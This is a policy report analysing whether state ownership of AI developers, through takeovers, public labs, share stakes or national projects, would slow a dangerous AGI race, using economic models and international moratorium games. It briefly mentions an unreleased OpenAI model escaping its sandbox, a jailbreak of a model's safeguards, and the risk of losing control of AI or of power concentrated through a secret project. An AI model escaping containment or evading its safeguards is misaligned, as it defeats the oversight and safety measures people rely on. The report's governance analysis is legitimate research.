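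The earlier example of a race with a negative expected value shows why rivals might slow down. In that example, winning was worth -12 to a company on average, and losing to an equally dangerous rival was worth -42. Suppose the only rival is instead a public developer whose AGI has a 10 percent chance, rather than 70 percent, of causing the catastrophe that costs every firm 60. Losing to it is worth -6, which is better than the -12 from winning, so the company would rather let the public developer build AGI first.

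This works only if the public developer is likely to win. If other dangerous companies are still in the race, a company that holds back may lose to one of them instead. In the example, the company would prefer to hold back only if the public developer would then win more than 83 percent of the time. Below that, a cautious public developer weakens the company's reason to race but doesn't remove it.

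### Three companies and a public developer

Gan's model does not include a public developer, but its formulas can show how much influence one would have. In an example made for this report, three private companies finish takeoff in month 18 and a public developer finishes in month 30. With Gan's contest sensitivity of 7.5 percent a month, a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize is proportional to e^(-0.075 × month of arrival). Arriving 12 months later multiplies the public developer's odds against any one company by e^(-0.9), or about 0.41. Each company therefore has about a 29 percent chance of winning (1/3.41), and the public developer has about a 12 percent chance (0.41/3.41).

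The public developer's entry lowers each company's chance of winning, previously one in three, by about four percentage points. This hardly affects the company's reason to hurry. The better odds from arriving a month earlier were worth 2.50 percent of its expected holdings before entry and are worth 2.48 percent afterwards. Even if the public developer finished at the same time as the companies, the figure would fall only to 2.41 percent. A company gains less from speed but also has less to lose in a catastrophe, and these two effects nearly cancel, as they do when one company slows down slightly.

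The fear of losing to a dangerous rival changes more, but not by enough. When a company loses, the public developer is the winner about 17 percent of the time. In the previous example, this improves the average result of losing from -42 to about -36, so winning is still better by 24, compared with 30 before. For the public developer to win 83 percent of the time against the other two companies, it would have to finish about 31 months ahead of them.

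To find the overall risk, suppose that each developer adds its own hazard, and that a newcomer is as dangerous as a company moving at the same pace. The companies then choose their best research shares in response. The last column shows the most favourable case, where the public developer adds no hazard at all:

| Public developer | Private companies' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if the public developer adds no hazard |
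|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| **New, finishing in month 30** | 48% | 79.5% | 74.6% |
| **New, finishing level with the companies** | 43% | 82.8% | 73.3% |
| **Takeover of one company, finishing in month 30** | 45% | 67.0% | 59.1% |

The public developer has the same pace and precautions in the second and fourth rows. The risk rises by 4.5 points when the state founds the developer, but falls by 8 points when the state takes over a company. Most of the difference comes from the takeover removing a company that was going at full speed. A new public developer can lower the risk only through its effect on the other developers, which is tiny in this scenario.

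The new developer also faces a tradeoff between influence and danger. If it is a year behind, the companies nearly ignore it. If it keeps level with them, they slow down a little more, but with only ordinary precautions, its own research adds more risk than the slowdown removes. Even a perfectly safe public developer that finished a year ahead of the companies would lower the risk only to about 69 percent.

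These figures probably understate what a public developer could do in the kind of race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. In Gan's model, every developer's research can cause a catastrophe, so a newcomer adds danger even if it never wins. If most of the danger instead comes from whichever AGI arrives first, a cautious public developer can reduce it by winning in place of a more dangerous developer. A government should want to know which description is more accurate before it founds a developer. An unreleased OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox is some evidence for Gan's model.

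The size of the prize also matters. In the example, the companies' reason to hurry changes little because the prize is worth exactly three times each company's existing business. If it were worth 12 times as much, a public developer that entered level with the companies would make them hurry more, by raising what each gains from improving its odds of winning by about 5 percent. A takeover followed by a small slowdown would make them hurry less, because it raises their chances of winning, whereas a public developer's entry lowers them.

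### A cautious objective that lasts

Public ownership can slow the race only if the developer's objective is cautious and rivals expect it to remain so. The developer must also be close enough to the frontier to affect the race, rivals must not speed up in response, and the project must not provoke a foreign race. Each condition is open to a serious objection.

The public developer's objective may not last, because governments change. In Gan's scenario, takeoff under a common rule lasts 69 months, longer than a four-year presidential term, and companies respond to the public developer they expect to face at the end. Suppose again that losing to a cautious public developer carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but that a later government might abandon caution and raise the chance to 70 percent. A company would prefer losing to winning only if the average chance were below 20 percent.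 A one-in-six chance that the policy changes raises the average to 20 percent, so the company would no longer prefer to lose, even if the public developer were its only rival.

Politicians may not want to maximise welfare. Poyago-Theotoky describes models in which a government prefers tax revenue, favours consumers or producers, or gives a public firm an objective that disguises the government's own. A government that wants to win an AI race could likewise describe its developer as a safety project. Private owners have no general reason to be more cautious, but government ownership alone does not ensure that a developer takes the public's losses into account.

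Even a government that wants to maximise welfare may do better by giving its developer a different goal. In an ordinary goods market with a fixed number of private firms, a public firm that maximises welfare produces too much, and giving some weight to profit can raise welfare. Yi and Wei, in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, studied a market such as electricity, in which a public supplier and a private one choose how much to produce. They found that the public supplier can sometimes raise welfare by giving extra weight to its rival's profit, or by trying to reduce that profit, depending on how far ahead each supplier reasons.

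The same logic applies to AI, but the right adjustment is different. A mandate to maximise welfare would let a public developer speed up whenever its leaders persuaded themselves that the benefits were large or the danger small. A limit on hazard or research share would leave them less discretion and be easier for rivals to check. But once the state can write and enforce such a limit for its own developer, it has already done much of the work needed to write one for all developers, and a common rule would lower the risk far more.

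### Staying near the frontier without adding danger

A public developer far behind the companies has little influence. The strongest objection to moving it closer is that it would have to join the race it was meant to slow. Extra compute could ease this conflict. As in the replay stage of learn-then-replay, a developer with four times a company's chips could match the company's full-speed pace using 12.5 percent of its own chips. If it had no customers, it could put the other 87.5 percent into safety research, and its hazard at full speed would then be about one seventh of the company's.

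In the example, that is still not enough to justify the government's entry. If a public developer of this kind finished level with three companies, the probability of catastrophe would stay at about 75 percent, even though the government had bought four times as many chips as a leading company owns. The small hazard the public developer adds would roughly cancel the benefit from the companies slowing down.

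The calculation assumes those chips are new. A government might instead outbid companies for scarce chips, which would leave the companies with less compute. In Gan's model, this alone would not slow them down. A company that lost a quarter of its chips would raise its research share from 50 to about 67 percent and keep the same pace, leaving less compute for customers. The model leaves out revenue from those customers, so a real company might not be willing to take that much compute away from them.

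The state can avoid having to catch up by taking over a company already at the frontier, but the company's researchers may leave. If they founded a replacement that reached the old company's position, there would again be three companies and a public developer, and the risk would be 79.5 percent instead of 67 percent. To keep the risk at the lower level, the state would have to retain the staff or prevent them from starting again at the frontier, which is one reason a takeover and a speed cap may have to be used together.

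### Whether rivals slow down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow when a developer commits to caution, and Delbono and Denicolò expect the same when a public firm replaces a private one. But in the draft by Bontems and Vercammen the private rival speeds up, and in Gan's baseline it hardly changes. A takeover depends less on rivals slowing than the entry of a new public developer does. If the other two companies in the example ignored the takeover and kept their research shares at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 68 percent. If nobody responds to a new public developer, its only effect is to add its own hazard.

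A different objection is that the companies might not be going too fast. Choi and colleagues showed that firms sometimes wait too long for a rival to test a risky product first. The survey describes a similar waiting game in research that is easy to copy, where a public firm helps because it does not hold back to copy others. In such a market, a public developer is useful if it moves fast. This argument is better suited to products that a firm can withdraw than to models that are dangerous during training, but it is a reason to find out why companies are going fast or slow before instructing a public developer.

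A public laboratory could also leave capability research alone and publish safety findings that every company can use, which would let it influence the companies without having to catch up with them. If it doubled the productivity of every company's safety research, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall to 44 percent, as it would with audits that had the same effect. That is a much larger reduction than any new developer achieves in the example. Nobody knows how much public spending this would require, or whether it is possible. Still, the comparison is a serious challenge to the case for building a state frontier model for the sake of safety.

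### Provoking a foreign race

Foreign governments may not believe that a state-owned developer is cautious. A project that its founders describe as a safety measure can look from abroad like a military programme, particularly if it works in secret. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing by one country makes its opponents more likely to race too. RAND's model of racing towards AGI suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger.

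Governments can also race against rivals who are not racing. *Are you really in a race?* points out that the American atomic bomb project continued after Germany decided in 1942 against a bomb project of its own. The United States later built up its missiles because it expected a Soviet build-up that never happened.

The risk of provoking another country affects a takeover and a new public developer differently. Suppose that public ownership might lead another country to start a full-speed project as dangerous as one of the three companies, and that the companies would not react to it. If the state takes over one company and slows it to finish in month 30, the takeover lowers the overall risk only if the chance of provoking the foreign project is below about two in three. If the state nearly halts the company, the takeover lowers the risk from 75 to about 73 percent even if the foreign project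 is certain to follow. A new public developer that finishes in month 30 with ordinary precautions raises the risk even without a foreign response, and any response raises it further.

Supporters of a public project reply that it could be open about its aims and invite researchers from other countries to join. That might reassure a foreign government that fears being left behind, and sharing the benefits would give that government less reason to build a rival project. But a government that opens its project to foreigners gives up some of the advantage that may have persuaded it to fund the project. If it keeps that advantage, foreign governments have only its promise that it will be cautious.

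## Choosing a form of state ownership in light of the record

In the last example, a takeover lowered the risk because the state slowed the company down. Economic models assume that a public owner would do this, since it counts the public's losses as well as its own. As far as outsiders know, no government has run a frontier AI developer, so evidence on how state owners behave has to come from other dangerous industries.

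### Nuclear plants and the profit motive

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the buyers had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the buyers would sacrifice safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at the reactors they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for nationwide trends and any lasting differences between the two groups.

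Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to those that were not sold, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output at the sold reactors rose by 10 percentage points over the same period, so the gain in safety did not come from running them less.

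Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect. The effect on initiating events was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Neither side found that selling the reactors made them less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is weak.

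The sellers were investor-owned, according to *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney 2019), although Hausman's abstract calls them "public utilities". The sales are therefore evidence of what happens when a private owner's profit depends more heavily on keeping a plant running, not of how state and private owners compare.

Hausman's explanation is that an accident shuts the plant and stops its income, so the buyers had a strong reason to maintain their reactors well. This relies on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one.

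The result gives only weak reassurance about private AI developers. A reactor owner that shuts down for a week of repairs loses a week's sales, but an AI developer that pauses for a week may also fall behind its competitors in a race for a much larger prize. The United States also has no AI regulator with powers like those of its nuclear regulator.

### Public and private owners under the same law

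*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares government owners with private ones under two laws that apply to both. For the Clean Air Act, it uses records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it uses records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 percent of these utilities.

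Their statistical models adjusted for the type or size of a facility, its past violations, local incomes and demographics, and differences between states and years. Public owners broke the rules more often, and regulators punished them less in some respects:

| Outcome | Facilities | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| **In violation during the year** | Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely |
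| **High-priority violator** | Power plants and hospitals | 20% more likely |
| **Health violations** | Water utilities | 14% more |
| **Monitoring and reporting violations** | Water utilities | 29% more |
| **Financial penalty after a violation** | Power plants and hospitals | 20% less likely |
| **Formal enforcement after a violation** | Water utilities | 3 points less likely, not statistically significant |

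The absolute differences are small. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be in violation in a given year, and a public water utility committed about one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public owners still did worse, but not by a statistically significant margin. Ownership was also not random, so public facilities may have harder jobs, such as serving places that private firms avoid, and statistical adjustments may not fully capture this.

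Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. A public manager who must spend money to comply with a rule needs political support to raise charges or spending, while a private firm can often pass the cost to its customers. Breaking the rule also has milder consequences for a public body. A fine on a city's water department falls on the residents the law is meant to protect, and a regulator can hardly close the only supplier. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

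The first explanation may not apply to a national AI project, which would probably have plenty of money. The second would apply more strongly, because a project that a president considered vital to national security would have more powerful allies than a water department and would be harder for a regulator to halt. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, but the pattern also held for federal drinking water facilities.

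Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky cautioned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can weaken accountability. He suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply. How the state organises its ownership can matter too. Some Indian states moved their coal plants into state-owned companies that managed themselves. Forced outages then fell by 25 percent, according to research that Benson (2019) cites in *Unbundling the Atom*. Fewer outages mean the plants were more reliable, but not necessarily safer.

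In the takeover example, a state-owned developer that finished in month 30 with ordinary precautions left a 67 percent probability of catastrophe. If lax compliance made its research 20 percent more dangerous than a private company's at the same pace, and the other companies didn't react, the probability would rise to about 68 percent. Its research would have to be about 2.3 times as dangerous as a private company's before the takeover stopped lowering the risk. A compliance gap like the one Konisky and Teodoro found would therefore do little harm if the state slowed the developer down, but whether the state would want to do so is more uncertain.

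### What governments want from ownership

China's national AI fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. In 2026 it was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, in the company's first round of outside funding. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in The Wire China, describes the fund's aim as self-sufficiency. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips, and state investment could tie its products more closely to Chinese hardware. Zhang does not suggest that the fund is meant to slow DeepSeek down.

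China can also influence its developers without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists model registration, data rules, government purchasing and compute allocation among the state's tools. It predicts that Beijing will avoid outright seizure, partly because a nationalised company could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and methods. Their stated aims were openness and less dependence on foreign companies, and the model was well behind the frontier when it was released.

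In the United States, most ownership proposals are about sharing wealth. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that the shares would go into a new sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The money would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders also wants to force a pause in AI development, but he has pursued that separately.

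Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly suggested a much smaller transfer, in which each leading company would give the government 5 percent of its shares (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*, summarising a Financial Times report). When asked in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The idea was still under debate in November.

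The US government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the best evidence of what the American state might do with more control. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The company wanted more restrictions than the state did, which is the reverse of the assumption in the economic models about public and private owners.

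In a later episode, by contrast, the state was the more cautious party, at least about releasing a model. The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies and a cloud provider improvising the decision, with no settled rule about who had the authority to make it.

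| Case | Declared aim | To slow or to win? |
|---|---|---|
| **China's AI fund and DeepSeek** | Self-sufficiency | To win, or at least not depend on rivals |
| **Switzerland's Apertus** | Openness and independence | Neither |
| **Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic** | Military use without a supplier's veto | To win |
| **Sanders's share tax** | Dividends and public spending | Neither |
| **Altman's and Trump's stakes** | A public share of AI wealth | Neither, though Trump wants the US to win |

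The closest thing to an official nationalisation proposal is a phrase in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. An article in the Cairo Review describes this as contingency planning and names four events that could bring Washington closer to a takeover: a model with dangerous new abilities, a large advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. After either of the first two, the government might be a cautious owner. But if it took over a company because the military needed its models, or because China had caught up, it would probably want the company to develop AI faster.

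### Who would set the pace

The main forms of ownership differ in who can order a slowdown and how many developers that order would reach:

| Form | Who sets the pace | Competitors at home | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full nationalisation** | The government | None, if it runs all the companies together | High compensation, military priorities, departing staff |
| **One national project** | The project's leaders and the government | None | Secrecy and concentrated power |
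| **Minority stake with control rights** | Managers, subject to the state's votes or vetoes | Same number | A regulator that profits from what it regulates |
| **Public laboratory** | The private companies | Same number, or one more at the frontier | Little influence, or another racer |
| **Open global investment** | Managers, within legal limits | One or several | Investors who resist limits |

**Full nationalisation** would let a government order every domestic developer to slow down. It would end the race at home even if the laboratories stayed separate, as long as their managers no longer gained from beating one another. Foreign competitors would remain, however, and in the earlier illustration with two national planners, the probability of catastrophe was still 53 percent.

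Paying for the companies would be difficult. At the trillion-dollar valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking, buying both would take more than a quarter of a year's federal spending. Those valuations also include the hope of winning the race, so a government that meant to slow down would be paying shareholders for gains it planned to delay. Taking the shares without payment could bring legal challenges. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a congressional report that warned of constitutional challenges to the Sanders bill, which would take only half of the shares.

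**One national project** would merge the leading laboratories, or license a single developer and close the rest. It offers the clearest chain of command for ordering a pause, and one team could share safety findings without helping a domestic competitor. But it could also combine the companies' chips and go faster than any of them did alone.

The worst danger of a secret government project is concentrated power. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after he had succeeded Roosevelt as president. AGI could do much of the work of intelligence analysts, police and soldiers, so whoever controlled a secret project might need little cooperation from anyone else to seize power. A project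 inside the security services would also face constant pressure to put military uses first.

**A minority stake** affects the pace only if the state uses it to influence decisions. Suppose the state took half the shares of every company and never voted them. The other shareholders would gain half as much from arriving early and lose half as much in a catastrophe, so the balance between the two would stay the same, and the racing hurdle in Gan's model would remain at 8.25 percent a month. A tax payable in shares would therefore not slow the race by itself.

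A fund that voted its shares in every company could do much more, because it would not mind which company won and would lose on all its holdings in a catastrophe. A small extension of Gan's hurdle shows the effect. Let λ be how much a company's managers value a dollar of a rival's worth compared with a dollar of their own company's. The hurdle becomes

(Nr + (1 - λ)k(N - 1)p) / (1 + λ(N - 1))

This equals the racing hurdle when λ is 0 and the common rule's hurdle when λ is 1. Suppose the fund holds a fraction s of each of three companies, the rest of each company belongs to a separate investor, and managers weigh each owner's interests by the size of its stake. Then λ = s² / (s² + (1 - s)²). If the fund holds half of every company, λ is 0.5 and the hurdle falls to 2.25 percent, which in Gan's baseline means a probability of catastrophe below one third. With Altman's 5 percent, λ is about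 0.003 and the hurdle barely changes, to 8.2 percent.

The calculation assumes that managers follow their owners' interests, but a founder with special voting shares could ignore the fund. The same influence that would slow the race could also raise prices, which is why competition authorities dislike one investor owning several rivals. Congress could limit the fund's votes to matters of pace and safety.

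A small stake could also carry a veto over specified decisions, an arrangement sometimes called a golden share. The state could then block a training run without owning much of the company. But this would slow only that company unless the state held a veto in all the others too, which would amount to a speed cap obtained by contract.

Zhang raises another problem with state shareholding in discussing the American proposals. A government that owns part of a company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition, because doing so lowers the value of its shares. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators fined public violators less often than private ones, which suggests the worry is reasonable. Separating the fund from the regulator would help, but a fund whose only duty was to pay dividends would have little reason to vote its shares for safety.

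**A public laboratory** like the one behind Apertus is the least disruptive form and needs no compensation, but it lets private companies set the pace. It can train researchers, test private models and publish safety methods, and its staff could tell the government what companies prefer to keep secret. Ministers may grow dissatisfied with a laboratory that trails the frontier, however, and pay for it to catch up. That would add another competitor to the race, which raised the risk in the earlier example.

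### A private alternative

Bostrom's open global investment model would leave AGI in private hands but let people and governments around the world buy shares in it. In his example, an American company sells several classes of shares with different voting rights. Foreign governments may buy them, with each country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The American government regulates the company and can stop it from developing more advanced models until it meets safety standards, but promises not to seize it or impose punitive taxes.

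Bostrom hopes that a rival country with a stake in the winner would have less reason to build its own AGI whatever the consequences, though he concedes that this is not enough at present to make rivals give up. He also argues that the model is fairer than nationalisation. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the comparison treats an election vote as equivalent to a shareholding.

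The speed of the race depends mainly on whether there is one company or several, which Bostrom leaves open. A single company with a large lead could pause to work on safety. Several companies would keep racing much as they do now, unless the same shareholders owned stakes in all of them and pressed them to slow down, as the state fund in the calculation would. Bostrom suggests that investors might spread their money across the contenders in case one wins everything. But he would also allow founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, which could let founders outvote the investors.

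The promises to investors could also conflict with a speed cap. Shareholders might see a limit that delayed profits by several years as a partial seizure, even though Bostrom's model permits safety regulation. The law would have to establish in advance that safety limits do not break the promise to investors. Bostrom also proposes that some data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded signal, so that no government could quietly take the company over. The same mechanism might enforce a pause, but it would let a group of foreign governments stop the company for other reasons.

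### The case for and against nationalisation

The best argument for nationalisation is that regulation may be too slow. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. A regulator that found a problem then might have to write an order, defend it in court and wait for the company to comply, while an owner could stop the training run the same day. Bostrom partly agrees. He compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgment because events move too quickly for written rules, and suggests placing officials inside the company if it remains private.

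Supporters can add that an owner sees all the evidence, whereas METR had to publish its findings about Anthropic with much of the best evidence redacted. They can also argue that decisions this dangerous should belong to people voters can remove. Shareholders, however numerous, have no duty to the people who would bear most of the losses.

Opponents reply that a government can get most of this control without buying anything. Arms manufacturers are mostly private, yet the state vets their staff, places inspectors in their factories and can put its own orders first. The Cairo Review expects the United States to treat AI developers similarly. The Fable 5 restriction was an early, badly organised example of such control. But it affected who could use a finished model, so it does not show that the government could stop a company from training the next one.

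The deeper objection to state ownership is that it concentrates power. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that even partial stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. While developers remain private, the company and the government can each refuse the other, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Nationalisation removes the company's ability to refuse. Supporters can answer that a private monopoly on AGI might be just as hard to restrain. That is a good reason to fear an unregulated monopoly, but it doesn't justify preferring one run by the state.

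This objection is strongest when a government takes over in a crisis, with no limits in place. Congress could reduce the danger by setting the terms beforehand. A law could hold any state-owned developer to the same speed cap as private companies, with the same outside assessors, and require Congress to vote openly on any exemption. Because regulators tend to be lenient with public bodies, the assessors would also need the right to report breaches publicly without the government's permission.

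## Extending a limit across borders

Congress can bind all American developers, public or private, but not Chinese ones. No institution has authority over both countries, so none can act as the global planner. If each government has its own reasons to comply, an agreement between them could remove some of the danger that remains when each country plans only for itself.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interests

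Critics of a moratorium usually argue that each state is better off racing, whatever its rival does, as in the first two-company table. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examined this claim in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two states competing to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant fields.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, so its safety level, s, is 0.85. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 - W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. If the winner loses control, both states get -C.

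Racing multiplies a state's odds against a pausing rival by e^b, where b = (1 - s)/σ and σ is technological uncertainty. The greater the uncertainty, the less speed helps. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ W(1 - P)(1 - e^(-b))/(1 - s) - 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sW(1 - P)(e^b - 1)/(1 - s) - 1

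If two states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these thresholds, each does better to copy the other. At C = 3, a state whose rival pauses can expect a payoff of 0.50 from pausing and 0.33 from racing. If the rival races, the state can expect -0.19 from pausing and -0.03 from racing.

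The thresholds change if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice:

| | Evenly matched | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pausing is an equilibrium** | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 3.6 |
| **Leader pauses even if its rival races** | C of at least 8.9 | C of at least 1.4 |
| **Follower pauses even if its rival races** | C of at least 8.9 | C of at least 16.4 |

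A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, though the leader still wins 62 percent of the time. Above 3.6, both pause, and the follower does not need to trust the leader, because the leader would pause anyway.

When W is 1, losing the race is worth nothing, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than coming second. A government that thinks a rival's supremacy would be as bad as losing control of AI has a C of zero, so it races. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value, the thresholds for evenly matched states would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

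Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most, since a president does not always share the public's worries. The model also understates the losses from pausing, because a state that pauses and wins gets the full value of superintelligence, with nothing subtracted for the delay.

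### Whether one winner takes everything

Abraham, Kavner and Moon are less optimistic in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND. In their model, only one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, but the other still receives B from adopting the technology. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. A cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is below one half.

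Accelerating against a cautious rival improves a country's expected payoff by (0.5 - x)(A - B), before subtracting c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent, that gain is 24. If c is below 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 24, joint caution is also an equilibrium, but a country whose rival accelerates should still accelerate, however large c is, because one reckless country imposes the whole cost on both and holding back adds no safety. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses may win and keep everyone safe, so it pauses if C is high enough, even when its rival does not.

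Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, c is only 10, and the countries' payoffs until then are the same whatever they do. A country that breaks an agreement has an advantage only until its rival notices and accelerates too. If that takes one round, the advantage is worth 10 percent of 24, or 2.4, which is less than c, so the agreement holds. If it takes six rounds, AGI has a 47 percent chance of arriving before the rival notices, the advantage is worth 11.2, and the agreement fails. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how quick detection can make an agreement hold in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

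In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, as their opponents assume. They argue that such an advantage may require a very large lead, which would be hard to keep. Current security cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, and a country about to lose might sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres. Turning better AI into military power may also require factories to build large numbers of weapons, which takes time.

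They illustrate their argument with a payoff table that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because domination is uncertain. Then they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation brings further benefits. With these payoffs, each country prefers restraint if its rival also holds back.

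Only the order of these numbers matters, and the last change assumes that the countries can cooperate and verify it, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Some reasons for doubting domination are themselves alarming, since a world in which nobody can win because losers bomb data centres is dangerous. Still, these doubts weaken the case for racing in all three analyses. A smaller winner's advantage lowers Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, and a larger B reduces the gain from accelerating in the RAND model.

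### How long a country has to respond

Six rounds of undetected cheating were too many in the RAND example. Gan estimated the equivalent in months by modeling a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose the gap is 60 units and the follower advances 10 units a month, 8 by learning from the leader and 2 through its own research. The leader is six months ahead at that rate. If the leader stops, the follower learns less each month as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/d, where d is the fraction of the gap that learning closes each month and u is the ratio of the follower's learning to its own research when the leader stops. Here u is 4 and d is 8/60.

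If both countries pause capability research but continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep acquiring chips, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In Gan's calibrated scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own capability research within that time.

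Gan then assigned illustrative values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both get 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 - 2.5)/(3.2 - 1.0), or about 32 percent.

As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project in time, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed cost, 1.5 pays for inspections that take 18 months on average to find a secret project, which gives a 32 percent chance of finding one within 6.9 months. The agreement therefore holds until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls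 below 6.9 months.

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Inspections cost half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Inspections cost twice as much** | It never holds |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months instead of six** | 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Equal countries, where a 12-month secret lead is decisive** | 12.4 |
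| **Equal countries, where a six-month secret lead is decisive** | It never holds |

The dates depend on invented values, so comparing rows is more informative than looking at any one date. If two countries are level, the one that cheats with a secret project takes the lead at once. The agreement can then hold only if a small lead is not yet decisive, which gives the other country time to respond. Doubt about whether one winner takes everything therefore matters here too.

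An agreement that deters cheating in this sense can still leave a country at serious risk. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Lowering that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require inspections about six times as intensive, which would cost more than three times what either country would accept.

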